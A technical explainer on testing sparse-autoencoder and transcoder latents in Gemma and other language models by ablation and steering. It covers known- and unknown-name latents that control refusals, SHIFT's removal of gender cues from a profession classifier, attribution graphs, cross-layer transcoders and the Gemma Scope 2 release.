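Almost any large edit changes what a model writes, so the result means little without a comparison. The usual control is to repeat the edit with random latents from the same dictionary. This is a stricter comparison than using random directions, which may hardly affect the model's output. With only a handful of random latents, however, the chosen latent could have the largest effect by chance. With ten, this would happen about 9 per cent of the time if the chosen latent were no different from the others.

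The control edits also have to be as large as the real one. This is easy for addition, because adding 100 units of any latent moves the activation equally far. It is harder for ablation, because a random latent is inactive on most tokens, so ablating it usually changes nothing. The chosen latent will then look important even if the model would react the same way to any change of that size. A fair control for ablation is a latent that is active on the same tokens at a similar strength.

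Unrelated prompts show whether the edit is specific. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a study of SAEs on a toy model, measures this with a ratio:

$$\text{ablation specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the targeted output}}{\text{average absolute change in every other output}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the edit disturbed all the outputs about equally. In a language model, the other outputs could be answers to questions on different subjects. Without this check, if editing a latent made the model worse at everything, that latent would appear necessary for whichever behaviour the researcher measured.

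### Why an ablation with no effect is weak evidence

If ablating a latent changes nothing, the model may still use the concept, because other latents or the error term can carry it too. Suppose the model prefers the right answer to its nearest rival by a score of 4, and two latents for the same concept each contribute 3 of that:

| Edit | Preference for the right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
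| None | 4 | right |
| Ablate either latent | 1 | right |
| Ablate both | −2 | wrong |

Someone who tested the latents one by one and recorded only the answers would conclude that neither matters. Recording the preference would reveal the effect in this invented case, but not if either latent alone were enough to produce the full effect in a later layer. Ablating groups of related latents helps with both problems.

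The edit may also miss the tokens where the latent is active. In Gemma 2 9B, Guo and colleagues found 311 cases in which ablating a latent had a non-negligible effect. In 130 of them, the latent was never active on the final token, so a researcher who checked only that token would have missed it.

A more thorough edit removes the direction from the model itself. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, weight orthogonalization subtracts whatever part of its output lies along the latent's direction $d$ (here a row vector):

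$$W' = W - W d^{\mathsf{T}} d$$

No layer can then write anything along $d$, including what the SAE would have assigned to other latents or to the error term. The edit can still fail to remove a concept that the model also represents along other directions. It is less specific than ablating one latent, since it removes everything that overlaps with $d$.

### Latents for known and unknown names

When a chat model is asked about a basketball player who isn't in its training data, it may answer "I don't know" or make up a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that influence which response the model gives.

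They took about 35,000 players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted the 2B and 9B base models to complete facts about them. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can get a fact right by chance, or can have learned about a player without recalling the particular facts in the database.

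They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and ran it through the default Gemma Scope dictionary for every layer. If $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names on which a latent is active, and $f^{\text{known}}$ is its share of known names, the latent's separation score for unknown names is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

The score for known names is the same difference with the sign reversed. Ferrando and colleagues computed the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by the lowest of its four scores. A latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 on everything. They also dropped latents that were active on more than 2 per cent of random tokens. The scores rose through the early layers of 2B and levelled off around layer 9.

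The best latent for unknown names in 2B is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the best one for known names is active on the correct versions. Famous names are easier to predict, so Ferrando and colleagues considered whether these latents only track how predictable a name's tokens are. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the token was 0.07 for the known-name latent and zero for the unknown-name latent.

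The latents miss many cases. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name latent in 2B was active on 53 per cent and the known-name latent on 6 per cent. In 9B, the figures were 55 and 22 per cent. Some titles may be common phrases or have appeared in the training data in another context. Still, ablating the unknown-name latent would have no effect on the roughly half of new songs where it is inactive.

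### Refusals and invented facts on demand

In the main experiment, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown names and counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases. They added each latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message.

In 2B, adding the unknown-name direction produced refusals on almost all questions for every type of name. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction slightly reduced refusals. It also led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when the unedited model had responded that it had no information about him. Orthogonalizing the weights against the unknown-name direction greatly reduced refusals, so the model seems to rely on this direction even without steering. Results for 9B were similar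 but weaker.

The steering strengths were between 400 and 550, around twice the length of a typical activation in the edited layers. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, normalization leaves the original contents at about 45 per cent of their usual strength, so the model might refuse simply because the edit has drowned out the name. For comparison, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, which would drown out the name just as much. Steering with the known-name latent, also at a large strength, moved refusals in the opposite direction, which drowning out the name can't explain.

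The choice of strength matters in another way, as the 2B chat model's replies to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to it, illustrate:

| Strength of the unknown-name latent | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find any information about him |
| 500 | Calls him a professional soccer player |
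| 600 | Unable to provide details |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1,000 | Changes his name to Barnhart and calls him a soccer player |

The refusals begin at less than half the strength that the main experiment used, and one strength within its range produced a false statement instead. This test used only one question, but the result suggests that the latent's influence on refusal is not an artefact of extreme strengths. More control prompts would help establish what the latent represents in the chat model. If raising it also made the model refuse to add two numbers, it would represent something closer to refusal in general than to an unfamiliar name.

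### How the latents affect recall

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the latents act. In 2B, attention heads in the early layers gather a player's name into its last token. Heads in later layers then copy facts about the player from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. For Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 20 extracts "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

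If the latents control that attention, editing them should change it. Ferrando and colleagues added 100 units of a latent at the name's last token only, a much smaller and more local edit than in the refusal test. They averaged the change in attention over 100 prompts and compared it with the change produced by each of ten random latents at the same layer and strength. They ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from another project and a strength of 20. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the chosen latent had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction.

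| Edit | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top known-name latent, on unknown names (attention should rise) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Top unknown-name latent, on known names (attention should fall) | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In 9B, the top latent for unknown names passed only 1 of the 10 comparisons, but the second-ranked latent passed 9. If Ferrando and colleagues had tested only the top latent, they might have concluded that 9B doesn't reduce attention to unfamiliar names in this way. Testing more latents makes a chance success more likely, but 9 out of 10 would be hard to explain by chance. The ranking measured how well each latent *detects* unknown names, and as in the steering experiments, the latent that detected them best didn't have the strongest causal effect.

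In another test, the model was asked whether it was sure it knew a name, and its scores for "Yes" and "No" were compared. Adding the unknown-name latent when the name was known moved the scores toward "No", and adding the known-name latent when the name was unknown moved them slightly toward "Yes". The unedited 2B model gives "Yes" the higher score even for names it doesn't know, so its answer is a less reliable sign of what it knows than its latents are.

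### How base-model latents came to affect a chat model

SAEs trained on a base model generally transfer fairly well to its chat version, but the transfer is more surprising here because the base model was never trained to say that it doesn't know something. These SAEs were trained only on the base model's activations on ordinary documents, yet their directions control when the chat model refuses.

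Ferrando and colleagues suggest that instruction training repurposed an existing mechanism. The base model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and it retrieved fewer facts for the unfamiliar ones. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training on examples that encourage refusals, to reduce invented facts. Learning from those examples required some signal that the chat model lacked the answer, and connecting refusal to an existing signal presumably changes the weights less than building a new one.

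The steering and orthogonalization results fit this account well, since the chat model responds both to adding the direction and to removing it, but they don't show that this direction is the only signal involved. Instruction training may have added others, which an experiment that starts from the base model's latents can't find. In Llama, raising the known-name latent did not reduce refusals, so the model may have had another reason to refuse.

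In chat models, Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that predict a wrong answer before the model gives one. The best latent in the older Gemma 2B chat model, which activates on phrases such as "remains under investigation", separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. They used this latent only for detection, so it could reflect uncertainty without influencing the answer.

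### Removing gender from a profession classifier

An edit can also test whether a system relies on a cue it should ignore. To set up such a test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

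They tested it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9 per cent of the time and the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. The ordinary remedy is to train on more female professors and male nurses. Marks and colleagues wanted a method that works without such examples, and named it SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

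1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's answers, and keep those with large effects. This left 67 latents from dictionaries throughout the model.
2. Have a person read the passages that activate each latent and the tokens it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. They judged 55 irrelevant. One of these was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept a latent for nursing words such as "RN".
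3. Ablate the irrelevant latents whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the original, unbalanced biographies with the ablations in place.

The effect is easiest to see on the biographies where the two cues conflict, which are those of male nurses and female professors. Let $q$ be the classifier's accuracy on the other half of the balanced set and $p$ its accuracy on the conflicting half. On a conflicting biography, a wrong answer about profession always matches the person's gender, so

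$$A_{\text{profession}} = \frac{q + p}{2}, \qquad A_{\text{gender}} = \frac{q + (1 - p)}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} + A_{\text{profession}} - A_{\text{gender}}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the accuracies that Marks and colleagues report, all in per cent.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Right when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 |
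| 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| 55 latents ablated, probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 |

Before ablation, the classifier followed gender in about three-quarters of the conflicting cases. Ablation alone made it follow profession in more than four-fifths of them, and after retraining it nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using the balanced labels, which SHIFT does not use. They couldn't run SHIFT itself on neurons because hardly any were interpretable enough for a person to judge.

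As another check, they used the balanced labels to choose the 55 latents with the largest effect on gender accuracy. Ablating these gave the same overall profession accuracy as ablating the latents chosen by human judgement (88.5 per cent), but lower accuracy on the worst of the four groups (62.9 per cent compared with 76.0). Human judgement therefore worked at least as well as the labels for choosing latents.

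However, gender is an unusually easy cue to remove. Many of the latents detected gendered names or pronouns, and a person can recognize such latents at a glance. A cue like social class would be harder to spot in a list of latents, because a biography may reveal it through many small details.

### The automated version on Gemma 2 2B

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of dictionaries and applied it to Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope SAEs as well as their own. They rank each latent by an attribution score:

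$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{f}_{\text{with}} - \bar{f}_{\text{without}})$$

Here $P$ is the classifier's weight vector, so $d \cdot P$ is how far one unit of the latent moves the classifier's output. The second factor is the latent's average strength on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then replaces the human judge, using five passages and five promoted tokens for each latent to rate how closely it relates to each concept. Its ratings agreed moderately with human ratings.

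Classifiers trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations relied mostly on profession, the reverse of the original problem, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated profession latents to make the classifiers follow gender. This isn't a useful goal in practice, but it tests the same ability to separate two cues. The table gives percentage accuracies on balanced data, with the last column computed as before.

| Professions | Matches profession | Matches gender | Follows gender when the cues conflict |
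|---|---|---|---|
| Professor or nurse | 86 → 65 | 64 → 83 | 28 → 68 |
| Architect or journalist | 80 → 55 | 69 → 94 | 39 → 89 |

These are the best results from any of the SAEs, so a typical dictionary would do worse, and the best one may not have come from Gemma Scope. To compare dictionaries, Karvonen and colleagues use the share of the possible improvement that an ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

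The ideal is a classifier trained directly on the wanted concept. If this classifier scored 98 per cent (an invented figure), the first row of the table would give (83 − 64) / (98 − 64), or 0.56. In layer 19, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries scored higher than plain ReLU ones, and their scores peaked at an L0 between 20 and 100.

SHIFT needs data with two entangled labels, and such data is rare. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added targeted probe perturbation, which works with any set of text categories. It checks whether ablating one category's latents harms only that category's classifier. SAEBench later included versions of both tests.

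In the second test, an *untrained* SAE with random weights, used as a control, did relatively well when the language model's filter was not applied. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its density, since about 9,000 of its latents were active on each token, while the activation has only 2,304 numbers. With so many directions, some will line up with a classifier by chance, and ablating those can harm the classifier even though none of them represents a concept. A high score is therefore informative only if the dictionary is reasonably sparse.

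Both tests show what a small classifier relies on, which depends partly on how it is trained. With large training batches on Gemma 2 2B, the classifier barely learned to use gender. The edited activation goes directly into the classifier, so the results don't indicate whether Gemma 2 would use gender when writing about a nurse.

Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B and measured demographic bias across several tasks. The ablations reduced bias without making the model worse at recognizing demographic groups, so stereotyping and recognition must be at least partly separate in the model. Choosing latents by estimated causal effect worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education. A researcher who tried only one method could have wrongly concluded that ablation can't reduce a bias, when the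 problem was the choice of latents.

### A mixed result for single-token latents

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests much simpler latents, each tied to a single token, across whole models. In each layer, it compares the effects of ablating these latents with the effects of size-matched random controls, and it corrects for the number of tests. The table gives the number of layers with a significant difference for Gemma Scope and for BatchTopK dictionaries.

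| Model | Gemma Scope | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 of 26 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 of 26 | 18 of 25 |

On Gemma 2 2B, the two sets of dictionaries agree almost everywhere. On Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope gives a null result in 17 layers, but the BatchTopK dictionaries show a difference in twice as many layers as Gemma Scope does. Many of the null results are therefore probably due to the dictionary, and they are weak evidence that the newer model seldom relies on such latents.

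The significant results also need careful reading, because a p-value depends on the number of latents tested as well as the size of their effect. At layer 9 of Gemma 2 2B, the test on 99 Gemma Scope latents gave a p-value of 0.004, while the test on 318 BatchTopK latents gave about 10⁻⁶⁷. The table counts both as significant, but neither p-value measures how much ablating a latent changed the model's output.

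## Transcoders: editing steps in a computation

Ablating a latent can show that a model relies on it, but not which earlier latents activated it or which later ones it affects. Researchers trace a behaviour from one step to the next using transcoders, which are networks that replace the model's MLPs. Suppose Gemma 2 identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas before it names the state's capital. A researcher can test that intermediate step by editing the transcoder latents for Texas without changing the prompt.

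### How a transcoder differs from an SAE

An SAE rebuilds the vector it receives. A transcoder receives an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$:

$$f = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Gemma Scope's transcoders use the same loss as its SAEs, with $y$ as the target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f \rVert_0$$

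Each transcoder latent has an encoder pattern for the MLP's input and a decoder direction in the MLP's output. Clamping a latent to $a$ still changes the output by $(a - f_i)\,d_i$, as long as the code keeps the error term, which is now the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

An SAE on the MLP's output describes the result of a layer's computation but not how the input led to it. To learn how a latent in layer 7 affects one in layer 8, a researcher has to trace the effect through the thousands of neurons in layer 8's MLP, whose responses depend on everything else in the residual stream. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that early work ablated every active latent in turn, which takes a separate run of the model for each one. Gradient estimates are faster but less accurate. A transcoder replaces the neurons with latents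 whose only nonlinear step is the threshold.

Attention and normalization still lie between two latents in different layers. Attention is nonlinear in how it decides which earlier tokens to draw on, but once those proportions are fixed, it copies information linearly. RMSNorm is also linear if its denominator is fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, therefore hold both at the values they had on the original prompt. The direct effect of latent $s$ on the score of a later latent $t$ is then

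$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = e_t \cdot (J\,d_s)$$

Here $f_s$ is the first latent's strength, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the second latent's encoder pattern. The matrix $J$ combines every route between the two latents through the residual stream and attention. Effects that pass through other latents are indirect and appear as chains of these direct steps. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* also finds that this part of the computation is strictly linear in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, when SAEs and transcoders are inserted.

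### Two latents with numbers

Suppose, with invented values, that a latent for Texas in layer 7 and a latent for Austin in layer 20 are both active on the same token. The overlap $e_t \cdot d_s$ is 0.6, and the normalization before layer 20's MLP divides the stream by 3, so the weight along the direct route through the stream is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. The Austin latent has a threshold of 8, and everything else contributes 7 to its score.

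| Strength of the Texas latent | Its contribution | Score of the Austin latent | Strength of the Austin latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (unedited) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| −20 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

The Austin latent's score changes in exact proportion to the edit, but its strength falls to zero once the score drops below the threshold. The Texas latent supplies less than a quarter of that score, but ablating it lowers the score enough to switch the Austin latent off.

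If the Texas latent is on an earlier token, an attention head has to carry the signal. Suppose the head gives that token an attention weight of 0.5 and, at full attention, would pass on 0.8 units of score per unit of the latent's strength. The overall weight is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a strength of 10 adds 4 to the score.

The overlap $e_t \cdot d_s$ is the same on every prompt, so it might seem possible to find circuits from the weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest such weights connect latents with no clear relation, because all latents share one residual stream. Some pairs have a large weight but are never active together, so the connection never matters. To filter these out, they multiply the weight $V_{st}$ by how strongly $s$ is active when $t$ is active too:

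$$V^{\text{expected}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_s \cdot \mathbf{1}(f_t > 0)\big]\,V_{st}$$

A weight of 0.5 between latents for French cooking and tax law would shrink to nearly zero. Another version, weighted by the strength of $t$, made many more of the top connections interpretable but handled inhibition poorly. Most circuit work therefore starts from a single prompt.

### The 2024 suite

The only transcoders in the 2024 release cover the MLPs of the 2B base model, with 16,384 latents in each of the 26 layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained them like the MLP output SAEs, except that they did not initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder or subtract the decoder's offset from the input. Both steps make sense only when the input and output are the same kind of vector.

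Anyone using these transcoders first has to move the learned gain of the RMSNorm before each MLP into the MLP's input weights. This leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the vector the MLP receives, and Lieberum and colleagues trained the transcoders on the altered vector.

Suppose the normalized vector is (1, 1), the gains are 2 and 0.5, and a latent's encoder pattern is (3, −3). With the gains folded into the MLP, the transcoder receives (1, 1) and the score is 0. Without folding, it receives (2, 0.5) and the score is 4.5. Both vectors have the right number of entries, so code that skips the folding would run without an error but produce wrong strengths. Lieberum and colleagues published the TransformerLens settings that do the folding.

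The Gemma Scope paper doesn't recommend a standard transcoder for each layer, so researchers choose their own. Two papers that both used "the Gemma Scope transcoders" may therefore have edited features from different dictionaries.

### Why the transcoders raised the loss more

At the same L0, the transcoders raised Gemma 2's loss more than the MLP output SAEs did. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small in 2024. Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

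1. Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger or more modern models. Gemma 2's MLPs, for example, multiply two sets of values together (a gated design), while GPT-2's do not.
2. JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
3. There may be an error in their transcoder code or in the earlier study's SAE code.
4. Other differences in training may favour SAEs. The GPT-2 study used a low learning rate and had no method for preventing or reviving latents that never activate.

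The GPT-2 comparison may have been unusually unfavorable to SAEs, or the Gemma comparison may have been unusually unfavorable to transcoders. The two results alone aren't enough to tell which.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also tested a Gemma Scope transcoder, at layer 13. The transcoder explained 63.7 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 69.9 per cent for an SAE, but its latents were easier to interpret. One of the researchers examined 50 random latents of each kind without knowing their source, and found a clear pattern in 27 from the transcoder and 15 from the SAE. Most of the difference came from latents that respond to surface patterns such as a single word. For latents about broader concepts, the counts were 11 for the transcoder and 9 for the SAE.

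Ye and colleagues then compared the transcoder's decoder directions with the output vectors of the MLP's own 9,216 neurons. Only 3.2 per cent of the latents matched a neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 66 per cent had no match above 0.3. The transcoder may separate concepts that the neurons mix together, as one would hope if the MLP holds concepts in superposition. But its training rewards only the right output, so it may reach that output by steps that the MLP doesn't take. They can't distinguish between these explanations. A chain of transcoder latents is therefore a hypothesis about Gemma 2 that researchers need to test by editing the model.

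### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how latents combined to produce the next token on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with transcoders and add each layer's error term back, so that every activation and output matches the original model's exactly. The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the latents active on each token, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Its edges are the direct effects $A_{s \to t}$. The edges into a latent add up to its score, apart from any constant offset. One backward pass from the latent computes all the edges into it.

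The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, so a researcher reads the texts that activate them and groups similar nodes into supernodes, such as one combining several latents for "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method good enough.

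Hanna and colleagues made the procedure available in circuit-tracer, an open-source library that supports Gemma 2 2B. It traces the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or when they account for 95 per cent of the probability, whichever comes first. Users can load a set of Gemma Scope transcoders for this model with the name "gemma", so everyone who uses that name gets the same files. Anthropic says that its Gemma graphs use these transcoders too. The same tools run in a browser on Neuronpedia, where users can view graphs and edit latents.

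### Turning off the Spanish latents

Hanna and colleagues used the Gemma Scope transcoders to trace the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the 2B model continues with "baloncesto", Spanish for basketball. The resulting graph has separate groups of latents for the subject and the language. Some of the basketball latents are active on "Jordan", as early as layer 1, and others on the final "al". The thirteen latents in the group labelled "Spanish / non-English text" are all on the final token, in layers 17 to 25.

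If the model chooses the subject and the language separately, editing the second group should change the language but leave basketball alone. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Spanish latents' strengths by −2 on every token except the beginning-of-sequence marker, and kept doing so while the model wrote:

| | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Unedited | "baloncesto en la NBA." |
| Spanish latents multiplied by −2 | "basket for the Boston Celtics." |

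The text changed to English and stayed on basketball, as expected from the graph. The paper describes this as ablating the latents, but the edit is three times as large as ablation. It changes a latent with a strength of 10 to −20, whereas ablation would change it to 0. The experiment shows that the directions can control the language, but it does not show whether ablation alone would have switched the text to English. The paper also gives only one continuation for each condition and no comparison with random latents.

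Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, ran those controls on Qwen3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it already represents "accountant" as the upcoming noun. In the models that got this right, the graphs contained latents for the upcoming noun, which fed into latents that promote "a" or "an". Ablating the noun latents made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Where the model had been wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, but multiplying random latents on the same token did not help.

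They then repeated the edit with all other latents frozen, so the noun latents could only affect the output directly. The effect was much weaker, which is good evidence that much of the influence passes through the later latents, as the graph indicates. An ordinary ablation could not have shown this, because it measures the direct and indirect effects together.

### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it. In the earlier example, the edge from the Texas latent contributes 4 because the head's attention weight is 0.5. If ablating some other latent lowered that weight to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.8, but the graph has no edge from that latent to the head.

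In Gemma 2, the latents that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown names change how much later attention heads attend to a name. A graph of a prompt containing such a name could omit this effect and make the latents look unimportant.

Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed in their editing experiments. This makes their edits a fair test of the edges in the graph, but it doesn't measure an edit's full effect in a model running normally. If attention is allowed to change in response to an edit and the result differs from the graph's prediction, the edges may still be correct. Researchers who report such an edit need to specify whether they kept attention fixed.

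Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path that reaches one can't be traced further back. The layer 13 transcoder that Ye and colleagues tested left 36 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that error terms are often so common that they block the important circuits.

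The graph also treats the errors as constants. In the real model, an edit in layer 7 changes the input to every later MLP, so those MLPs' errors change too. Suppose the Austin latent's score of 9 includes 4 from error terms. Ablating the Texas latent directly removes 2 from the score, but it may also raise or lower that 4 by an amount the graph can't predict. Ameisen and colleagues found that edits to Anthropic's models mostly had effects in the direction their graphs predicted.

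Each attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not its general method of addition. Lindsey and colleagues describe addition as a case where this is misleading. The graphs show latents that act as a lookup table for particular combinations of digits, but other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. The transcoder may have broken one continuous structure into many pieces. An edit to one piece could still change the answer as predicted, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the graph shows the model's general method.

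### Cross-layer transcoders

A model often strengthens the same concept over several layers. Per-layer transcoders, such as Gemma Scope's, then need a separate latent in each layer, and the graph contains a long chain of near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a latent contribute to its own layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. Its prediction for layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

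$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, f^{\ell'}$$

The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors of all layers plus a sparsity penalty, so the layers must be trained together. One latent can then replace a chain of latents in successive layers.

Gemma Scope has no cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma 2. Hanna and Piotrowski trained two sets for the 2B model, which Neuronpedia lists among its open resources. The larger set has 2.5 million latents, or about 98,000 per layer (Hanna and Piotrowski, *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*), six times as many per layer as the Gemma Scope transcoders. Each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it contributes to, which works out to about 80 billion numbers, roughly thirty times the language model's parameter count. The circuit-tracer library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them as needed.

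With the second set, researchers get shorter graphs and can check whether a circuit appears in more than one dictionary. It is less clear how much more accurate the second set is on Gemma 2. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two designs on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally did better for the same number of parameters, though per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". CLTs also remain hard to train. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several on Qwen3 8B, and even the best left 27 per cent of the variance unexplained, so error nodes are still a problem.

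Editing a CLT latent is more complicated because the latent contributes to many layers. Suppose it adds 2 units of a direction in each of layers 16, 17 and 18. If a researcher removes the contribution at layer 16 and lets the model run, the real MLPs in layers 17 and 18 may already add less in response. Also subtracting 2 in those layers would count part of the effect twice. Constrained patching, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced, avoids this by holding the MLP outputs in a chosen range of layers at their original values and changing them only by the edit. Layers after the range run normally, but other latents within it can't respond to the edit.

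### Swapping Texas for California

Hanna and colleagues used the larger CLT set to test the Dallas example. The graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" contained a group of Texas latents between "Dallas" and "Austin". A second graph, with Oakland in place of Dallas, had a group for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original strength. That is presumably their strength on the Oakland prompt, since if they were at zero on the Dallas prompt, multiplying by ten would change nothing. They constrained the edit to layers 16 to 21.

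The published probabilities are for a rewording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and cover the five likeliest tokens before and after the edit:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not in top five |
| Fort | 3.6% | not in top five |

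The most likely token changed from the capital of Texas to the capital of California. The probabilities of "not" and "the" barely changed, so the edit doesn't seem to have disrupted the model in general. This is fairly strong evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step toward the answer and that later layers use that representation.

This result is weaker evidence about how much the model normally depends on this step. The edit used strengths far outside the usual range, and Hanna and colleagues report only the combined edit, so the separate effects of suppressing Texas and adding California are unknown. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut paths in the graph straight from Dallas to Austin. Those paths may explain why Austin kept a probability of 8.7 per cent, or the edit may have left some of the Texas signal in place.

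The California latents could also have promoted "Sacramento" as one of many words associated with the state, without any step that retrieves the capital. Making the same edit on a prompt that asks for the state's largest city would test this. If the latents supply only the state, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles, and Sacramento should remain unlikely.

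## Gemma Scope 2 and what it changes for edits

Several limits of the 2024 release came up repeatedly in these experiments. Experiments on chat models mostly had to use dictionaries trained on base models, general latents did not activate on some words that fit them, and only one base model had transcoders. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, with wider coverage and several changes to training. Some of these changes should make edits cleaner, but the release includes no test of that.

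### Coverage of Gemma 3

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes (270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B), each as a base model and a chat model. The release covers every layer of all ten models with transcoders and with SAEs at the same three sites as before. The table summarizes the inventory in Google DeepMind's technical paper. Every dictionary in the table also has a chat version.

| Dictionary | Model sizes | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
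|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, transcoders | all five | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs, transcoders | all five | four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| SAEs, residual stream only | all five | four layers | 1M | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | all five | the same four, jointly | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M, 1B | all layers, jointly | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

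The four layers lie about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. In the 1B model, which has 26 layers, they are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22.

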